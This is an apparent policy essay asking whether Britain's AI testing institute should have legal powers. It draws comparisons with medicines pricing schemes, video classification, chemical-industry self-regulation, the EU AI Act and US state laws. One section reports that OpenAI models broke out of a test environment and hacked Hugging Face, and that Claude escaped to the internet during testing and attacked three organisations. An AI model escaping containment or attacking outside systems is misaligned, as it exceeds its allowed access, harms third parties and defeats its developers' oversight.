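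Companies that don't join the voluntary scheme go automatically into a statutory one under 2018 regulations. Taylor Wessing's *Eli Lilly and AbbVie pull out of VPAS* (2023) therefore questioned whether the voluntary scheme was really voluntary. Ministers set the statutory repayment rate by regulation after consulting the industry. They aim for "broad commercial equivalence", meaning neither scheme should be much cheaper than the other (LexBlog's *UK government sets out 2026 branded medicines statutory scheme repayment rate* (2026)).

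Ministers can still require information from a company that leaves the voluntary agreement, because the Health Service Medical Supplies (Costs) Act 2017 gave them that power over companies that make or supply medicines for the NHS. Officials also use sales data from both the voluntary and statutory schemes to calculate the voluntary rate, according to *The 2024 voluntary scheme for branded medicines pricing, access and growth* (2025), so a company's sales are still included in the calculation after it leaves.

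Suppose a company sells £110 million of newer medicines to the NHS in 2026. Of this, £10 million comes from a drug with a new active substance, first authorised less than three years ago, which is exempt under both schemes. The company pays the levy on the remaining £100 million. It owes £14.5 million at the voluntary rate of 14.5%, or £16.5 million at the statutory rate of 16.5%, so membership of the voluntary scheme saves it £2 million.

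The saving has not always been positive. The table applies the headline rates at various dates to annual sales of £100 million, all subject to the levy.

| Date | Voluntary rate | Statutory rate | Saving from joining the voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 26.5% | 24.4% | –£2.1 million |
| From April 2023 | 26.5% | 27.5% | £1.0 million |
| Early 2025 | 22.9% | 15.5% | –£7.4 million |
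| From July 2025 | 22.9% | 23.4% | £0.5 million |
| 2026, as first set | 14.5% | 24.3% | £9.8 million |
| 2026, as revised in June | 14.5% | 16.5% | £2.0 million |

### AbbVie and Lilly leave

In January 2023 the American companies AbbVie and Eli Lilly left the voluntary scheme. Its repayment rate had just risen from 15% to 26.5%, while the statutory rate was 24.4%, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Two major drug manufacturers pull out of voluntary repayment arrangements* (2023). Leaving saved them money at first, but the government was already proposing to raise the statutory rate to 27.5% that April, so any saving was likely to last only a few months.

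Money was therefore probably not the companies' main reason for leaving. In *Leading global pharma firms exit UK drug pricing agreement*, the ABPI called the departures a protest and a warning to the government. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *'A global outlier'*, it also said that global boards found a levy imposed by law easier to justify than one their company had agreed to. The statutory alternative made it easier for these companies to stop cooperating, because they could leave the agreement without leaving the British market.

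AbbVie and Lilly still had to pay the levy on their sales after they left the agreement. The government had less control over where they invested. In 2022 the two companies spent €460 million on manufacturing facilities in Ireland. The levy may have influenced such decisions, but so may taxes and other factors, and the industry had an interest in blaming the levy.

### The 2025 gap and the American deal

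By early 2025 the statutory scheme had become much cheaper for companies than the voluntary one. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Impact assessment branded health service medicines amendment regulations 2025* (2025) put the difference at 7.4 percentage points and warned that the schemes might fail to control costs if it remained. Companies had a strong financial reason to leave the voluntary scheme, and the government could not remove that reason until it had consulted and changed the regulations. The new statutory rates took effect in July.

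Five months later the gap had widened in the opposite direction. Alistair Smout of Reuters reported that Britain had promised the United States to keep the voluntary rate at or below 15% for three years, as part of a deal to cut American tariffs on British medicines to zero. The voluntary rate for 2026 fell to 14.5%, but the statutory rate was still 24.3%. Companies had until 16 December to choose between the schemes (EMJ GOLD's *VPAG 2026 rate set at 14.5%, post US tariff deal*).

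In June 2026 the British government announced a cut in the statutory rate to 16.5%. The American deal also required this cut, because it committed Britain to keeping the schemes broadly equivalent (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Branded medicines levy cut under statutory scheme* (2026)). Companies had complained about the levy for years, but the large reduction came when the American government made the levy part of a trade negotiation. In autumn 2026, AISI's access to new models similarly depended on the American government.

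### When each design fails

Whether the law ATVOD enforced applied to a company depended on where the company controlled its service. This test works well for a company with strong ties to Britain, such as Channel 4, which would find it very hard to move. It fails when a company can easily move control abroad and keep its British customers, as a website can. It also works badly when the definition of who is covered is unclear, because the regulator spends its time arguing about coverage and companies come to distrust it before it has examined their products.

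The medicines levy depends on sales to the NHS, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters or staff. It can avoid the levy only by no longer supplying the product, which would lose it revenue and may deprive patients of a treatment. The government has to take a threat to withdraw seriously when a drug has no good substitute. Some AI developers have made similar threats about their own products.

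The government also has to keep adjusting a statutory default. If the default becomes cheaper than the agreement, as in early 2025, companies gain by leaving. If it becomes much harsher, as at the start of 2026, companies may join only because they can't afford to refuse, and the government should not mistake that for goodwill. Keeping the two equal avoids both problems but leaves little financial reason to join, so companies have to value something else the agreement offers, such as a say in its terms or the 15% ceiling.

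The EU's AI rules contain a default of this kind, since companies that do not sign the code of practice still have to meet the legal duties behind it. A British version for model testing might let developers negotiate timing and methods with AISI, and apply standard legal requirements to any developer that did not sign an agreement. The government can calculate a levy from sales figures, but AISI needs the developer's help to run a full test. A developer that refused to sign could obstruct the standard test too, so the law would also need a penalty that did not depend on completing it.

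## Does the law itself change behaviour, or is the threat of it enough?

British companies that cooperated with voluntary regulators often expected something worse if they refused. The Spectator pointed out in 1970 that drug makers knew defying Dunlop's committee would bring legislation. If that expectation was the main reason voluntary schemes worked, we can learn little from their success about how companies behave when nobody expects a law. In that case, ministers could also get much of what they want by threatening to legislate, as long as companies believed them.

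### How a threat works

A company can compare the cost of cooperating with the expected cost of refusing, which is the cost of a law multiplied by how much refusal would raise the chance of one. Suppose cooperation costs £1 million and a law would cost the company £10 million. If refusing raises the chance of a law by 20 percentage points, it has an expected cost of £2 million, so the company cooperates. If the company is one of a hundred similar ones and its refusal adds only one point, the expected cost is £100,000, so it does better to refuse and rely on the others to satisfy ministers. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) makes the same point, that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, not just the firm at fault.

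Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that regulators in Japan and Europe can use the threat of stricter rules to get companies to join voluntary programmes. Such a threat is conditional, because companies may prevent the law by behaving well. When a law is certain, a company cannot prevent it by cooperating, but may comply early to be ready.

### A law that nobody could enforce

In 2009 the British government discovered by accident that the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) had no enforceable law behind it. The BBFC, a regulator founded in 1912, gives films their age ratings.

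The BBFC's legal role in video dated from a panic over "video nasties", violent horror films that reached British homes in the early 1980s. Prosecutors could use only the Obscene Publications Act 1959, and juries sometimes found a film not obscene. The Video Recordings Act 1984 set a simpler test. With a few exemptions, distributors had to submit every video to the BBFC, and supplying an unclassified one was an offence (Gough Square Chambers, 2015). Selling a video to someone below its age rating was also an offence. The BBFC could demand cuts or refuse classification, which gave it approval power over a whole industry's products. By 2009 it was cutting or refusing about 4% of the videos it saw, down from a peak of about 12%.

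In August 2009, officials preparing another bill noticed that the government had never sent the 1984 Act to the European Commission in draft, as a European directive required for rules that could restrict trade. MCV's *Age ratings law in disarray* reports that Barbara Follett, a culture minister, told the industry that the Act's classification and labelling rules could not be enforced against individuals in British courts.

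The offences had been unenforceable since 1984, so the law itself did not change that August. Prosecutors had still won about 2,600 cases because nobody in court had noticed the mistake. For 25 years distributors had obeyed a law that they wrongly believed the courts could enforce. This somewhat supports the view that expectations matter more than statutes.

The government notified the Commission on 10 September and had to wait three months before legislating. Parliament then repealed the old Act and revived it unchanged. The *Video Recordings Act 2010* (2010) received royal assent on 21 January, about five months after the discovery.

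### What distributors and shops did

The British Video Association, the main distributors' body, immediately promised that its members would keep submitting their videos. In December the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Publication of Video Recordings Bill* (2009) praised retailers for keeping to the age ratings. The BBFC (2010) later reported that the "vast majority" of distributors had continued to submit their videos, and that entertainment retailers had kept to the ratings.

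The number of videos submitted nevertheless fell. Hansard's *Video Recordings Bill (Allocation of Time)* (2010) records two MPs quoting a BBFC briefing that gave falls of 11% in September, 20% in October and 38% in the first half of November. Ed Vaizey, the Conservative spokesman, presented these as separate falls for each period. Don Foster, the Liberal Democrat, seemed to treat the first as a figure for the year to September. Vaizey's reading is almost certainly right. If these were running totals, and videos normally arrived at an even pace, fewer videos would have been submitted by mid-November than by September, which is impossible.

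Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because submissions of films and DVDs were already declining for the third year in a row. That decline could account for the September drop. It explains less convincingly why the drop more than tripled in about two months, although the later figure covers only half of November and the MPs did not give the numbers behind the percentages. A missing submission also doesn't prove that an unclassified video went on sale, since the distributor could have postponed the release.

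The BBFC's two accounts are consistent only if a minority of distributors were responsible for many of the missing videos, or if those still submitting sent fewer titles. The BBFC also had a different motive each time. When it briefed MPs, it wanted its legal backing restored, and in its annual review it wanted to show that companies valued its ratings "beyond a legal obligation". Producers of pornography had the most to gain from skipping classification. Of the 341 DVD submissions that the BBFC cut in 2009, 208 were in the R18 category, which means only licensed sex shops may sell them. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown showing whether these producers were the ones that stopped submitting.

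### What prosecutors could no longer do

Prosecutors had to drop their cases. Officers in Milton Keynes returned 550 unrated DVDs to the seller from whom they had seized them, and Manchester abandoned three cases involving 3,000 videos. A newsagent in Cheltenham displayed hardcore films above the ice cream cabinet. In Brent, three high street stores escaped prosecution for selling age-restricted games to children. Some councils faced legal action for having tried to enforce the Act.

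Siôn Simon, the minister in charge of the bill, told MPs that officers were finding "more and more cases" of people exploiting the loophole. He may have been right, but the examples MPs gave don't establish it. They named incidents in about 14 places, and some of the abandoned cases probably began before August. Britain normally had 100 to 200 prosecutions under the Act each year, or roughly 40 to 80 in five months. The incidents could therefore reflect the usual amount of lawbreaking, which officers could no longer punish.

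In June 2010 the Court of Appeal held that old convictions were safe despite the mistake, according to the barristers' chambers Brick Court Chambers (2010).

### Why five months is a weak test

Every distributor knew the law was coming back. Officials notified the Commission within weeks, and the main parties supported the bill. A distributor that released an unclassified film in October would have had to stop selling it in January or get it classified. Films it had already submitted to the BBFC kept their ratings. Even a company that didn't care about children or its reputation had good reason to keep submitting anything it hoped to sell for more than a few months.

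The lapse therefore removed enforcement, but companies still expected it. Large distributors did not abandon the system as soon as they could, though the evidence suggests that some others did within weeks. The episode cannot show whether the large distributors would have stayed for five years while cheaper, unclassified rivals took their customers. Vaizey noted that the Act also helped British distributors by keeping out unlicensed imports, so they had commercial reasons to want it back.

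Online video offers a longer comparison. In 2008 the BBFC and the industry set up a voluntary rating scheme for downloads and streaming, and by the end of 2009 it had issued more than 8,000 certificates. The BBFC designed this scheme under threat of law too, knowing that a European directive would soon require some regulation of on-demand services. But that regulation did not make BBFC ratings compulsory, and companies continued to join. By 2022, the ratings appeared on 29 services, and Netflix had them on everything it offered in Britain, according to Film Stories' *The annual BBFC report* (2023).

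This is the best British evidence that a voluntary system can last without an imminent law. But ratings are unusually easy to volunteer for. Research for the BBFC found that 71% of adults used them at least sometimes when choosing what to buy, so a rating helps a company sell its film. The voluntary system worked less well for music videos, most of which the 1984 Act exempted. The BBFC said in its review of 2010 that "some distributors" submitted them voluntarily, even though MPs from several parties were then pressing to end the exemption.

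### American chemical companies without sanctions

A company can submit a product or join a scheme without behaving any better. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a well-known example. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

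Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress once a year. No outsider had to check the results, and the association never expelled anyone for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other companies. It used the annual reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories above a certain size must file with the government. The data covered 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. There were 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the factories.

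A ton of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a ton of another, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the size of spill that would trigger an emergency report. A pound of a substance with a one-pound reporting threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a substance with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and scored each factory by how far above or below that level it was.

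Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said members had improved more slowly than the industry as a whole. The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with outside verification. Those changes may have improved the later programme, but they do not contradict the finding about the earlier one.

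A more serious objection is that the dirtier companies that joined may have been on a different pollution trend from the rest. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They relied on factors that should affect whether a parent company joins but not how much a plant pollutes. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list both studies among those that found voluntary programmes counterproductive at worst, and cite other researchers who found such programmes quite effective. The answer may also depend on the type of harm. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reports results more favourable to the programme. An explosion damages the company's own plant, so a company has more reason to prevent one than to reduce emissions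 that drift over its neighbours.

Responsible Care operated under the threat of government regulation. The association existed partly to protect its members from it, and King and Lenox note that a few bad performers can bring regulation on everyone. But with well over 100 members and no outside checks, a company could do very little and still benefit from the programme's reputation. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. He adds that they also seem to need clear and impartial evaluation. Without it, nobody can tell which companies are ignoring the threat, so the threat has little force.

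Frontier AI has few leading developers, so a refusal by any one of them could noticeably raise the chance of a law. Major model releases are also hard to miss, which makes it fairly easy for outsiders to find out that a company skipped a test. It is much harder for them to discover that a company gave testers too little time or ignored what they found. The threat of legislation should therefore do more to get models submitted than to make the tests useful.

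### Separating the law from the threat

The clearest test would be to abolish a law without warning and with no prospect of its return. Britain has had no such case. The video episode came closest, but the government promised to restore the Act, so the threat of the law remained.

The next best evidence would come from a case where the threat of a law faded without one being passed. This happened with pesticides in 1972, when ministers dropped their licensing bill. British manufacturers seem to have kept clearing their products, which suggests that they had reasons other than the threat. Uncleared imports became a problem again within a few years, but prices could explain that just as well as the dropped bill could. Officials also had no reliable count of uncleared products before or after the decision.

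If companies respond mainly to the threat of a law, most of the change should come when ministers announce it, and little when it takes effect. New medicines fit this pattern, since companies were already submitting nearly all of them to Dunlop's committee. But gaps in factory inspections and in checks on older medicines remained until the government had powers to fill them, even though the industry had known for years that a law was coming.

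The press is the clearest British case of a threat failing. Northern & Shell left the complaints system while ministers were planning a communications law, and the large publishers later rejected a recognised regulator even though Parliament had passed section 40. They correctly judged that ministers would not carry out the threat.

Ministers have made a similar threat to AI developers since February 2024, when they said they would consider binding requirements, but they have postponed the promised bill. If the threat kept companies cooperating, they should have cooperated less as a law came to seem less likely. The interruption of September 2026 doesn't test this, because the companies were reportedly responding to Washington. AISI could check its own records to see whether developers now give it fewer days with each model, or agree less often to switch off the safeguards, than they did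 when a law seemed close.

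## What has happened where AI testing already has legal force?

The European Union's AI Act has required companies with the most capable models to test them since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026. California has a narrower law, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. The US federal government's testing framework has no legal force, but the government has other ways to put pressure on developers.

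| Regime | What companies must do | What they may decline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents, answer formal requests, and give the Commission access when it decides to evaluate a model | Signing the code of practice; sharing documents before a formal request |
| US federal government | Obey export controls when the government imposes them | The testing framework of August 2026 and, officially, government approval of who receives new models |
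| California, from January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents | Using outside testers |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar publication and reporting duties | Using outside testers |

None of these laws makes a developer wait for a government test before it releases a model.

### What the EU requires

The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The company providing such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.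 A developer therefore can't escape these duties by moving control abroad, as Playboy did, but it can avoid them by not putting the model on the EU market.

The developer does the testing itself. A code of practice published in July 2025 turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies must write a safety framework before release, setting out what triggers an evaluation and how they will reduce risks. By the time a model goes on the market, they also send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office mostly reads other people's results, as Dunlop's drug committee did, but unlike the committee it doesn't have to clear the product before release.

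The code's first draft was closer to AISI's work. According to The Decoder, it called for independent testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". In the final version, companies must use outside evaluators unless the new model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Companies could use the second exception often if few evaluators count as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what qualifications and independence to expect.

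### Who signed the code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

Some signatories signed grudgingly. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that xAI called parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, while Google warned of unintended consequences. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's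 refusal suggests that companies had a choice. Dividing the code into chapters also helped, because xAI objected mainly to rules on other subjects and could still accept those on safety.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in another way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks signatories mainly against the code, and it promised to treat those that needed time to carry it out as acting in good faith. Companies that have not signed must explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi adds that signatories expected smaller fines.

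There is little evidence that the Commission has treated the two groups differently. When it first used its powers, in August 2026, its technology chief Henna Virkkunen said it had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some. That could have favoured signatories, but she named no companies, and Meta did not immediately say whether it had received a request. The two companies known to be under inquiry, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the full code, but that did not protect them once something had gone wrong.

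### A year of duties without enforcement

For the first year, companies had legal duties that the Commission could not fully enforce. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, so the panel could not issue warnings for about ten of the twelve months.

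Companies disclosed little when the Act required information they disliked giving. Developers had to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models, but many published very little and some published nothing, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of these omissions may have been lawful, since developers had two more years to comply for models already on the market in August 2025. Still, Virkkunen said the Commission had also written to companies that ignored its informal questions about copyright. More than 30 companies received formal requests on the subject.

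Most video distributors behaved better during the ratings lapse of 2009, but they had a commercial incentive, because a rating helps sell a film. AI developers have a reason to withhold a detailed list of their training data, since it may help authors sue them.

### The Commission's powers

The EU's power to demand information is set out in far more detail than "access" would need to be in a British bill. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can reach. It sets the deadline and can specify how fast the model must respond and how many queries it must handle. The developer may not impose limits that would seriously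 hamper the evaluation, and may have to switch off logs that would let it watch the testers.

These provisions address several of the complaints about voluntary testing that Charnock and colleagues collected, such as query limits and restricted interfaces. They do not solve the problem of limited testing time, because the power to set deadlines for access does not give the Commission a right to several weeks with every model before its release.

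The Commission can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds, on first examination, that the company has broken the Act. This power is weaker than medicines licensing, because a model is lawful until the Commission acts, and the Commission needs a suspected breach as well as a danger. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its findings.

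Euractiv describes a ladder of enforcement measures similar to Ayres and Braithwaite's. The Commission asks for information, then repeats the request with the threat of a fine, and can then evaluate the model, order changes or fine the company for breaking the rules. By early December 2026, its known actions had not gone beyond the bottom of this ladder.

Staffing may be one reason. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. AISI had more than 100 technical staff but no powers. A regulator that can demand a model's weights may still lack the staff to examine them properly, although the Commission can appoint outside experts to do it.

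### The agents that escaped

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, so the Act's reporting duty seems to have worked in at least one case.

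Both companies then gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every instance in which a model had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed. The scientific panel contributed questions.

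This is the clearest evidence so far of what compulsion adds. A company that volunteers documents can describe a well-known incident and leave out a smaller one that is not public. If a regulator formally asks about every breach, the company would have to lie to leave one out. The replies have not been published, so it remains unknown whether the Commission learned of new incidents.

The Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic when Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected these to open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information.

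Cooperation has survived to the extent that both companies answered. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' engineers now speak less freely to officials, a change some drug companies noticed after 1971. The threat of an investigation gives them a reason to be guarded, since an early and candid account of a mistake could later support a fine. Under the procedural rules, anyone who volunteers documents for a formal case also accepts that the accused company's outside lawyers and experts may see them. This is fair to the accused, but it might lead a rival developer or an independent tester to keep quiet.

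### Does the Act cover research?

Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can punish either company, because both escapes happened during testing. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development done before a model goes on the market. Its drafters wanted to leave scientists alone until they had a product. On a plain reading, the Act does not cover a model that escapes from a laboratory before its release, even if the model breaks into a real company.

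The Commission can also argue that the Act applies before release. The Act requires companies with systemic-risk models to assess and reduce dangers that may come from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale or use. That wording would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the plans think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials and neither company planned to attack anyone, so it helps the Commission less than it might seem to.

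The case may depend on which models were involved. If a model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, the company owed duties for it at the time, and testing the model is unlikely to have suspended them. If the model was unreleased, the Commission has to rely on the word "development", or on a weakness in the company's safety procedures that also affected its released models.

ATVOD spent much of its early years in similar disputes about which services the law covered. The uncertainty matters more for AI models, because a model may be most dangerous in the months before its release, when its developer is still finding out what it can do. Britain's 1978 genetic engineering rules had the opposite gap, since they covered laboratory work but not factory production.

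### Outside evaluators

In August 2026 the Commission asked developers, among other things, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. Under the Act, only the Commission and experts it appoints can compel access, so other evaluators need an agreement with the developer.

The AI Office is now considering whether to expect more. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over a long period. The organisers want advice, particularly from people who have already done this work, on how long evaluators should stay, who settles disputes about what they may see, and when a company may delay or redact their findings. As with Dunlop's committee, officials are gaining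 experience from voluntary practice and may use it to write firmer rules.

The Commission could have difficulty finding independent experts. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The people who know most about testing frontier models have often learned it under such contracts.

### Has the law kept models out of Europe?

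Companies have withheld AI products from the EU, but the best-known cases are weak evidence against the AI Act. In June 2024 Apple postponed a set of AI features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A month later Meta said it would withhold from the EU a forthcoming model that could process images, because regulation was too unpredictable. Meta was then in dispute with European data protection authorities over training AI on people's posts. Both decisions came more than a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

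Britain is a useful comparison because it has similar data protection rules to the EU but never adopted the AI Act. If a model is late in both, the Act is probably not the reason, but if it is late only in the EU, the Act is one possible cause. Another is competition law, which was the issue when British iPhone owners got some Apple features months before those in the EU. Companies may also stagger a launch because they are short of computing power or need to support more languages, and it can suit them to blame regulators instead.

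The US government, not the EU, imposed the export controls that kept Anthropic's models from European users in June 2026. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could compel anything. A company ordered to hand over its weights might well still leave the European market, but the Commission is not known to have tried to issue such an order.

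### The American framework nobody has seen

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. It had not published the framework by 10 September, when CBS News reported on the delay. Without the text, outsiders could not check which models it covered, what the companies had agreed to, or what would happen to a company that declined.

In July Constantin described a government programme called Gold Eagle, under which officials approved who could use certain new models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen which organisations received its Mythos cybersecurity model, and OpenAI had run a similar scheme. The White House called participation voluntary, but two anonymous people familiar with the matter told CNBC otherwise. That is limited evidence, but the recent export ban makes their account plausible. If they are right, the companies' participation was what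 Black calls coerced self-regulation, although the threat came from an existing power rather than a future law.

Companies have cooperated so closely with the US government that they have reportedly withheld models from British testers. American testing bodies received Mythos 5.1, so officials appear to have learned a good deal, but the public has learned very little. It is unclear how the framework treats a developer that stays outside it. Export controls are a poor response to such a developer because they hurt foreign customers and do nothing to make the model safer at home.

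### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires disclosure. As signed in September 2025, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used none can report that. The state does not test the model or approve its release, and the maximum penalty for a breach is $1 million, which is little for the largest developers.

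The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Under its narrow definition, losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, though a separate category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped and hacked a company without hurting anyone might not qualify. The EU's broader questions cover events that a Californian developer could lawfully withhold.

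SB 53 does more than the AI Act's evaluation rules to encourage people to volunteer information. It protects certain employees, including those responsible for safety, who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. Braithwaite's mine managers, who quietly asked the inspector to insist on a repair, show why such protection is useful.

New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. Under the version agreed with legislators, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat offenders will face fines of up to $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no record yet on any of the three outcomes.

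The overlap between these laws makes staying outside the EU code less attractive. A large developer that sells in both Europe and California has to explain its safety methods in both, and much of the work is the same. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document from an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. Meta can decline to sign the EU code, but California still requires it to publish a framework if it trains a model large enough to qualify.

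Outsiders can use published frameworks to compare what companies promise, but not to check whether they keep those promises. The incident reports would be better evidence of this, but California exempts them from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year.

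## Should Britain's AI testing institute be given legal powers?

The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. On 6 December 2026 its business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that no single country could pass a law requiring independent tests of those models before release. Ministers now hope for an international agreement, while two parliamentary committees want them to act at home. People who favour a law disagree about whether AISI should be the regulator or have no role in enforcement.

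### The bill that never came

In a response to the Commons science committee, ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would shortly consult on binding rules, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. These rules would have applied to companies. Ministers also promised AISI a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, but this promise amounted only to legal recognition.

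Press reports in 2024 said the bill would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. No bill followed. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give AISI statutory powers, Feryal Clark, a science minister, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". Kanishka Narayan gave the same answer in April 2026 and said AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions. Work on compulsory testing before release lapsed that year.

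When AI is regulated at the point of use, the medicines regulator oversees AI in a diagnostic device, for example, and the financial regulator oversees AI in a bank. This suits harms that depend on the setting, but a bank's regulator can do little about a fault in a model that thousands of other businesses also use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, though these businesses are often less able to spot the risks. Some dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, involve no regulated business. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a post by the blogger oliritchie, argues for these reasons that the models themselves should be regulated.

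### The government's case for waiting

In autumn 2026, ministers did not rule out a law. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own technology (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

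In a speech the same day, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he compared AISI's engineers to Britain's first factory inspectors. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament therefore created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. AISI is in the reverse position to the mills before 1833, since it already has the experts but has no law to enforce.

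On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain would seek through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies. He offered developers AISI's help with independent evaluation but did not say they would have to accept it.

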